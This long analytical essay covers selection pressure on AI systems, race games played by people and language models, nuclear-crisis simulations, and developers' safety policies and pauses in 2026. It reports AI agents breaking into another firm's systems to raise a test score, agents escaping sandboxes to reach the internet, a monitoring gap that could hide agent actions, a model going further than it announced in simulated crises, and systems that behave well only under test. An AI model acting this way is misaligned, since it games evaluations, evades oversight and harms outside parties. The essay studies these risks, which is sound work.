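An agent can't help anyone without resources, so instrumental convergence also applies to an agent that serves a compromise of many values. Such an agent might even take power from humans because it believed that most of the universe would approve.

Oesterheld also argues that it would still matter whose values an AI system started with. If a million civilisations each build one, changing the values of one system shifts the compromise by only a millionth. But the compromise guides what happens in a million places, so the total effect is as large as it would be without the compromise. He isn't certain of this argument, but if it is right, people who disagree about values would still have a reason to compete over who builds the system.

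Stronger agents elsewhere don't protect an agent from its neighbours. A civilisation beyond the observable universe can't send help, and the makers of a simulation might have reasons not to interfere. Oesterheld's argument also gives an agent little reason to trust its neighbours, because an agent's own choice is useful evidence about others only while the agent knows little else about them. Once it can watch a rival build weapons, it learns almost nothing more about that rival from its own restraint. Oesterheld therefore thinks his argument has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, where ordinary cooperation through repeated contact matters more.

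Agents that never accept the argument for cooperation are harmless if they are far away. Oesterheld grants that 99.99% of agents might be like this, but thinks cooperation would still be worthwhile because a vast number of others would remain. On Earth, one such agent could be enough to destroy an agent that had disarmed. These agents may be common, since 14 of the 20 people defected when Hofstadter ran a similar game with friends and colleagues. The idea has limited support even among researchers interested in it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject, the idea isn't currently one of the center's research priorities.

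Oesterheld expects that even a committed cooperator might punish a neighbour that kept defecting. In the example above, the cooperator values being exploited at 3 and mutual cooperation at 4, so it would gain if the neighbour began to cooperate, and unconditional kindness would give the neighbour no reason to do so. If hardly any distant cooperators shared the neighbour's goal, being exploited would be worth nothing to the cooperator. It would then have as much reason to defend itself as any other agent, even if that meant becoming the strongest on Earth.

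## Whether selection would make AI systems compete whatever they want

Satiable goals, bargains and cooperation with distant agents all depend on what an AI system wants or how it reasons. But if some types of AI system spread faster than others, they will eventually make up most of the population, even if none of them cares about power or wants to spread. This process, called selection, depends on relative success because a type can increase its share only by outpacing the others.

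### Variation, retention and fitness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will probably shape advanced AI and that the most influential systems will therefore be selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. They don't mention genes, so they can also apply to things like web browsers. Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft's newer browser shares Chrome's underlying technology.

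- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things.
- **Retention.** New versions resemble earlier ones. This holds when developers adapt an old model, and even when they train one from scratch, since they reuse designs, data and training methods.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Cheap and accurate systems attract users. A system that runs through a company's daily operations may also last longer than one that the company can easily switch off.

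AI systems already meet all three conditions to some degree, so Hendrycks thinks the open question is how strong selection will be. There may be less variation among AI systems than their number suggests. If a million copies of one model all have the same goals, selection among them can't favor some goals over others.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable ones. Hendrycks also applies it to a system that takes over someone's job. This definition is broad enough to include a power loom, so one can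 accept that selfish systems will spread without expecting them to seek power.

Selection rewards whatever increases a type's share of the population, and being the strongest individual only sometimes does that. Hendrycks makes this distinction himself. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer successors than one that spends them on creating similar agents to help it. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators, and he thinks a system obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession.

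### From 1% to a majority

Suppose that 1% of AI systems belong to a type whose numbers grow 5% faster per cycle than those of all the others. A cycle is however long it takes to replace one generation of systems with the next. The type starts with 1 system for every 99 others, and each cycle multiplies this ratio by 1.05. It has a majority after n cycles if

1.05ⁿ > 99

which first happens at n = 95.

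| Cycles | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 95 | 51% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

The formula doesn't include population size. The slower systems could double in number every cycle and still shrink to less than 1% of the total. This need not be a problem for an agent with a goal that can be fully satisfied while resources keep growing, but if total resources are fixed, a smaller share means fewer resources.

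Ninety-five cycles take almost 24 years if each lasts three months, but only about three months if each lasts a day. Hendrycks expects very short cycles once AI systems can change their own code. The size of the advantage also matters, since a type that grew 20% faster would need only 26 cycles and one that grew 1% faster would need 462.

The result also depends on how reliably the type passes on its advantage. If 2% of its new copies lose the trait each cycle, its share levels off at about 58%. If more than about 4.8% lose it, the type never spreads.

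The advantage must also last. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that technology now changes so quickly that different practices become advantageous before the most competitive ones can take over. If the 5% advantage in the example disappeared after 20 cycles, the type would have reached only 2.6%. Assadi warns that this protection could end if technological progress slowed.

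### Who does the selecting today

At present, people mostly decide which AI systems spread. During training, developers reward some behaviours and discourage others. They then choose which models to release and which to build on. Buyers choose among the released models, and competitors imitate the popular ones.

Disobedience is usually a disadvantage at each of these stages. If a coding assistant used its customers' computers for its own projects, it would lose customers, and its developer would probably retrain or withdraw it. Dogs vastly outnumber wolves without having had to overpower anyone, because people keep and breed animals that suit them. People's selection of AI systems could similarly favour compliance over the pursuit of power.

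Hendrycks gives several reasons not to rely on this. Users reward systems that seem useful, so one that tells people what they want to hear may spread just as well as an honest one. Tests may favour systems that behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's cars, for example, cut their emissions only while regulators were measuring them. If developers remove every power-seeking system they detect, the remaining power-seeking systems will be those that best hide it.

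Some buyers may also want fewer restraints. A company might make more money with a system told not to get caught breaking the law than with one told never to break it, because the first has more options. Hendrycks sees little difference between such a choice and natural selection, because competition largely dictates what the company chooses. But a system that breaks the law for its owner is still doing what its owner wants, so the example is better evidence that obedient systems could harm other people than that systems would escape their owners' control.

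His historical evidence has a similar limit. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, performed much better and were much harder to understand. Competition can evidently remove a safety property that people would have liked to keep. But a system can be less transparent without being less compliant, and today's language models can follow instructions in ordinary language, which Deep Blue couldn't.

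The case for compliance gets weaker as AI systems take over selection. If they designed their own successors and decided where to run copies of themselves, pleasing people would help them spread only while people still controlled something the systems needed, such as electricity or chips.

### Competing without changing one's values

Selection changes the population's values only if some values make an agent better at competing. Paul Christiano doubted that any do in his 2013 post *Why might the future be good?*, arguing that evolution doesn't seem to favour self-interest because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack. This is instrumental convergence again, but it is reassuring here because agents with kind values have the same reasons to compete as selfish ones.

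Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the idea to AI systems that don't share human goals. The assumption is that whatever such a system does to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous, gain as much influence, and decide later what to use it for.

In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI system controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the system does. Humans would therefore keep 99% without having to defeat the system.

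Christiano presents this both as an assumption to use in arguments and as something researchers could try to make true. Some ways it can fail matter much more than others. If half of the human resources belong to people who don't care about the long run, the AI system's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 2% and no further. But if the AI system's resources grow 5% faster per cycle than the humans', as in the growth example, the humans are in a minority after 95 cycles.

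Wei Dai, who proposed that AI systems could merge instead of fighting, doubted in the comments that people could match an unaligned system. They might not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI system that respected its users' mistaken wishes could also fall behind one that simply pursued a goal. Christiano answered that the system should serve what its users would want on reflection. If they told it to start a car company because cars sound profitable, it could instead work out how to make them money and keep them in control of that money. He conceded that people might still give resources to an unaligned system because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

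### Why values and competition might never separate

A patient agent can put off using its resources for what it values until the competition is over, but if the competition never ends, it could wait forever. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson expects that our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless somebody stops evolution. An agent that used its resources for anything else would gradually be outnumbered by agents that used all of theirs to reproduce.

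Successors are a further problem. Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age or die, that error correction could preserve their goals indefinitely, and that somebody could reset a system whose goals had drifted. But an exact copy of an old system may compete poorly, and a system that designs a better successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals.

A system that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip checking their goals, and even a small gain in speed could eventually give it a majority. A careful system can't solve this by copying its rival, because it would have to stop protecting the values it was competing for. How well a system can compete while keeping its values therefore depends on how easily it can check a successor's goals. Advanced AI systems might be better at checking goals than human developers are.

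Assadi uses the spread of farming to show that competition can produce a world almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. In a more extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, AI systems could stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

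The outcome needn't be this bad. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano's 2013 post, concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future because so many unknown factors would interact.

### When competition favours cooperation

In a talk in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that intense competition needn't eliminate everything except the desire to reproduce. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, but no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less left for others, so specialists can survive. Other species can also specialise against a very common one, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. If the faster type's advantage in the growth example shrank as it spread and disappeared at a 30% share, that type would never reach a majority.

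Millidge also argues that competition creates cooperation, since a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone. He thinks human kindness and friendship came from this, as did anger, which makes people punish cheats. AI systems might cooperate better than people because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember every past dealing and inspect each other's code.

Selection favors cooperation only when agents have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and deal with each other repeatedly, so that they can build reputations. Their power doesn't have to be exactly equal. If one system has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each, the seven can stop it by acting together, because they hold 70% between them. Once one system has more than half, no coalition can match it.

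People commenting on the talk objected that AI coalitions might not include humans, and that agents who cooperate only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. Millidge mostly agreed, but replied that competition can produce goodness, though it doesn't always. Hendrycks had compared humans' position to that of ravens, which people seldom cooperate with because ravens have little to offer. He also notes that chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops viciously. Cooperation can therefore move the contest from individuals to groups, and the outcome then depends on the groups' relative strength.

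### What could stop selection

One dominant AI system could end selection between rivals by preventing anyone from building a rival. A binding agreement could also end it if the agreement stopped everyone from adopting advantageous practices that they would rather avoid. Assadi adds that a strong defensive advantage could do the same, because it would let each community ignore what its competitors were doing.

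He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of these will exist. Suppose you give world government a 60% chance, strong coordination a 60% chance if there is no world government, and defensive advantage a 60% chance if there is neither. The chance of none of them existing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If nothing else could prevent competition from deciding the future, then to be consistent you must give that outcome a probability of at least about 6%.

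Even a dominant system might not end selection completely. Parts of a very large mind might start copying themselves at the expense of the whole, which Millidge compares to cancer. Distance makes this harder to prevent, because a message to the nearest star system and back takes more than eight years, so a branch there would have to act mostly on its own. Hanson worries that a government strong enough to stop evolution would let civilisation slowly rot, and that such a government would work only until it met aliens who had kept competing.

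Hendrycks suggests a less centralised authority, in which many AI systems band together, with human help, against any system that tries to dominate the rest. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. It would fail against a system stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members conspired against people.

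The strength of selection therefore depends on who does the copying, how much the systems vary, how many of them are independent, and whether any authority has power over them. A single system could make a billion identical copies of itself without selection changing its values. Thousands of independent systems that redesigned themselves would be much more exposed to selection, unless somebody could remove the dangerous ones. In the growth example, removing 5% of the faster type's copies every cycle would stop it from spreading, if the authority could identify those copies.

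## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Selection could make AI systems compete even if none of them had the goal of winning. Researchers have studied how individual competitors behave by putting people and language models in artificial races that reward speed and put cautious players at a disadvantage. Several of these races use versions of the same game.

### A race in rounds

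*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced a race in which two developers each play safe or unsafe over many rounds. Safe play reduces a developer's payoff by c and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play has no such deduction and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers share a benefit b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of losing everything, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

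*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs in full. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance that anyone detects unsafe play, a developer earns the following in each round:

| | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe play always earns more within the round, so only the risk of losing everything discourages it.

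If the finish is near, the final prize is much larger than these amounts. If half the prize counts as 1, two safe developers get 1 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets the whole prize, or 2, and finishes in two thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much in the model. Its expected payoff is therefore 3 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

| | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
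|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe against safe | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Both play unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p is 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, the pair does better if both play safe than if both play unsafe. But the players in the model copy whichever strategy has been earning more. If opponents are evenly split, safe play earns 0.5 on average and unsafe play earns 2.25(1 − p), so safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play spreads even though the players would do better if they all played safe.

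Below 33%, racing gives the racers a higher average payoff in the model, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could do harm in that range. That conclusion counts only the racers' welfare. The boundaries stay the same when racers share the damage from a disaster, but if a disaster hurt millions of bystanders and their losses were counted too, caution would be justified at a much lower p.

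The outcome also depends on the length of the race. At p = 60%, unsafe players dominate a short race, but safe players and players who copy their opponent's last move take over when the finish is so far off that the benefits of each round outweigh the prize.

Cimpeanu and colleagues varied who competes with whom. Letting players race only their neighbours on a grid made almost no difference. Unsafe play became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few, as in many business networks. They suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few firms. Such influence is plausible in industries where firms imitate each other, but less so between two governments.

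### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. From the fifth round on, a race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Each round, players earned the amounts in the first table, in units worth two pence. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

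The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The next table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, calculated from these rules.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
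| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher levels, players earn far more when both play safe than when both play unsafe. But as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the slightest lead guarantees a win. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who plays unsafe just once in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even at the 90% level, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, and expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99.

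People played unsafe more than half the time at every maximum risk level, with average rates from the second round on of 64.0% at 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play unsafe. The temptation to play unsafe in a single round could help explain the first result, since a higher maximum adds much more risk to habitual unsafe play than to an occasional unsafe choice.

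The researchers added the 10% risk level later, after people's behavior had differed from the model's predictions. Unsafe play was significantly more common at this level, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the risk level had no significant effect from the second round on.

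The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players may have feared being left behind, or they may simply have been retaliating.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to continue. All these patterns come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions failed.

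The experiment also doesn't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group who earned a bonus for reaching a fixed number of steps, regardless of what anyone else did, would help show how much of the risk-taking came from wanting to be ahead. The stakes were also small, since a setback cost the winner a few pounds and nobody else anything, whereas a developer of dangerous AI would be risking other people's lives.

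### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game. The game kept the prize of 100, the three maximum risk levels and the rule that only a winner can suffer a setback. Most of the models are small, cheap versions, although the paper calls them frontier models.

In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) did so less often, GPT-5.4-nano (54%) did so about as often, and the three Gemini models (73% to 83%) did so more often. The table shows how rates over the whole race varied with the maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The figures for people leave out the first round.

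| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, playing unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk. Its overall rate of 33% is about what it would be if it always played unsafe at the 10% risk level and never at the other two. For two identical players who stick to one action, that policy is best, giving each player 61 at the lowest level and 59 at the others.

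GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its choices followed a different pattern. For people, the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, the AI model closest to people on this measure.

People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 players' histories into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three. Part of this difference may come from the design, because people played strangers while each model played a copy of itself. A model that starts safe and copies its opponent never faces unsafe play in such a race, so it can look as if it would play safe against anyone. Races between different models would show whether the cautious ones stay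 cautious against a Gemini model that nearly always plays unsafe.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Armstrong and colleagues and Polborn disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Neither model's results support a simple rule that they do, but adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, so these races can't settle the dispute.

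The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which action. Larger models may well do better, but they don't report the same test for the seven models that raced.

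### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play heads of state against each other in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. There was also a small chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the player had chosen.

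At least one side sent nuclear signals, such as raising its alert level, in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

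Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. This suggests that a model could behave much more dangerously if it believed a contest had a finishing line, as talk of an AI race implies. The evidence is thin, though, because there were few games and those with deadlines also had different stories.

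Claude's announcements were least reliable when the stakes were highest. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive actions. If AI systems negotiated like this, they would have good reason to demand inspections rather than rely on promises.

A much larger study found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 situations. They varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the situations that were crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and recommended using them in less than 2%.

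These figures conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. His percentages count games in which a model crossed the line at least once, and games averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Their models also advised on only one decision, with no opponent who kept escalating and no score to win. Both differences would make extreme choices rarer in Jensen and colleagues' results.

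The models' advice on arms races was mixed. When asked whether a state should try to get nuclear weapons, they said no at least 99% of the time. But when asked whether it should cooperate with an arms control agreement, GLM, a Chinese model, said no 72% of the time and Gemini 69%. The models may have given some of these answers because they had only two options. In a small follow-up with a "none of the above" option, they picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Conditional cooperation is close to the recommendation from the RAND model for countries that distrust each other.

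Calling a model a hawk or a dove can be misleading because these answers are unstable. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. The answers also varied with the acting country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

### Rivals or allies

The opponent and the task affect whether models look competitive. Payne describes an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. The research organisation METR found that large numbers of OpenAI agents also worked together outside such games, in an incident in July 2026.

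Neither finding shows how models feel about other models, if they feel anything. A model that exploits its opponent in a game may be trying to get a good score. Agents may work together because it helps with their tasks, without any loyalty to other AI systems. To detect loyalty, researchers would need to test whether a model helps another model when doing so makes its own task harder, and compare that with how it treats an ordinary program or a person in the same situation.

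### Playing a racer and wanting to win

A model told to run a company in a race shows how it plays that role, which may have little to do with how it would act on its own behalf. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing how much risk the company's executive liked to take. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the gambles people chose beforehand had almost no connection with how they raced.

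The role-playing results still matter in practice because companies and armed forces will give AI systems roles. A system that races recklessly when its instructions mention a rival is dangerous even if it doesn't care about winning. But the results provide little evidence about whether AI systems value being ahead, which premise 3 requires.

A better test would use the two deals from the debate about relative gains. Researchers would give a model an ordinary task and offer it extra computing time that would help. It could take 10 hours while another system gets 12, or 8 hours while the other gets 5. The instructions should not mention a company, a race or a rival, and the other system should be unable to affect the model's work. A model aiming only to do its task well should take the 10 hours. If it repeatedly took the 8 hours across different wordings, that would be evidence that it valued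 being ahead.

Researchers could then change one thing at a time. If the model switched to 8 hours only when they told it to play a competitive company, the role would explain the choice. If it switched only when the other system could later use a larger share to take its hours away, it would be acting like the states in Powell's model, which care about relative strength because a stronger state could use its advantage against them.

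The researchers would first have to check that the model understood the offer and would give up something to get more computing time. Otherwise, they would learn nothing from its choice. They would also have to make the offer real and part of ordinary work, because a model that recognised a test might again play a role, choosing whatever it expected the testers to approve of.

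## What developers and states have done under competition

In the experiments, people and models often raced even when they would all have done better by being cautious. Real developers and governments have far more at stake, and their conduct bears on premise 4 of the argument for racing, that racing gives a better expected outcome than restraint. Their conduct can show whether competition leaves anyone free to hold back, but it can't show that racing is the better choice, because a company can race and be wrong.

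If competition leaves developers no choice, we would expect them to shorten their tests, weaken their safety promises, and stop only if their rivals do. In 2026 developers did weaken their promises, but two of the leading ones also paused work without waiting for anyone else. The evidence about testing is thinner and mixed. A company's actions are better evidence than its stated reasons, although outsiders often have only the company's word for both.

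### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

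The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ties its commitments to what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
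| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the dangerous case in most of the formal models. A single competitor can also void either promise to delay by catching up or neglecting safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, so it can still stop in those cases but is no longer obliged to.

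The promises to delay also take effect late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic added that the second criterion is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays level.

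Anthropic's stated motive fits the race account closely. According to the news site Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is Polborn's result, which holds only if a second careless system adds no further danger. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew its promise because of what rivals might do, as a hunter in the stag hunt leaves his post because he doubts the others.

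The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's promises. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals made no similar commitments, so the old promise was never absolute. But competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when competition gets harder.

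Other developers have written similar conditions into their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. If several companies have clauses like these, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. The existence of these clauses doesn't show that any company has used them.

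### Companies that stopped anyway

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

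In September, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month.

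Eleven days is a short time to secure a system that agents could escape from. On October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses at the company in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

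These pauses are only weak evidence against the race account. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it might pause even if it cared only about winning.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because the company says no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, after already moving dozens. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

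Part of this effort helps Anthropic compete. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters that make the company's models harder to steal, and a plan to protect its research methods in the same way. A leading company that wanted only to stay ahead would have good reason to do this. The work on alignment is harder to explain as self-interest, at least in the short run.

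The delay was also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time. The company also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and two other updated models on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

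In the same post, the blogger asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, in which it told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it against theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger, though very sceptical, believes that the schedule changed in some way.

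Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. This is the clearest case on testing time, and it goes against the prediction that competition makes developers rush to release. But one company's delay of one model doesn't show how long testing usually takes across the industry, and OpenAI's quick return to training in October fits the prediction better.

### What a pause costs

Advocates of racing say that a company that stops will lose its place. Amodei agrees that stopping sets a company back. He wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays". He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but his figures for the gaps between companies allow a rough check of its size.

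Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart, and that American and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months apart. If a company's nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. So a company that pauses alone loses ground mainly to other American companies, and a law that bound all of them would prevent most of that loss.

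American companies could lose even less ground to China, because Chinese developers learn so much from American work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Suppose drafting puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the gap between the best models on each side may barely change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power to take away more of the lead, but probably not all of it. It concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. That depends on Chinese companies continuing to rely on American work, and a long pause would give them a strong reason to stop.

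The stock market's reaction to the delay is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which obliges some funds to buy. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. The company's value had also fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion.

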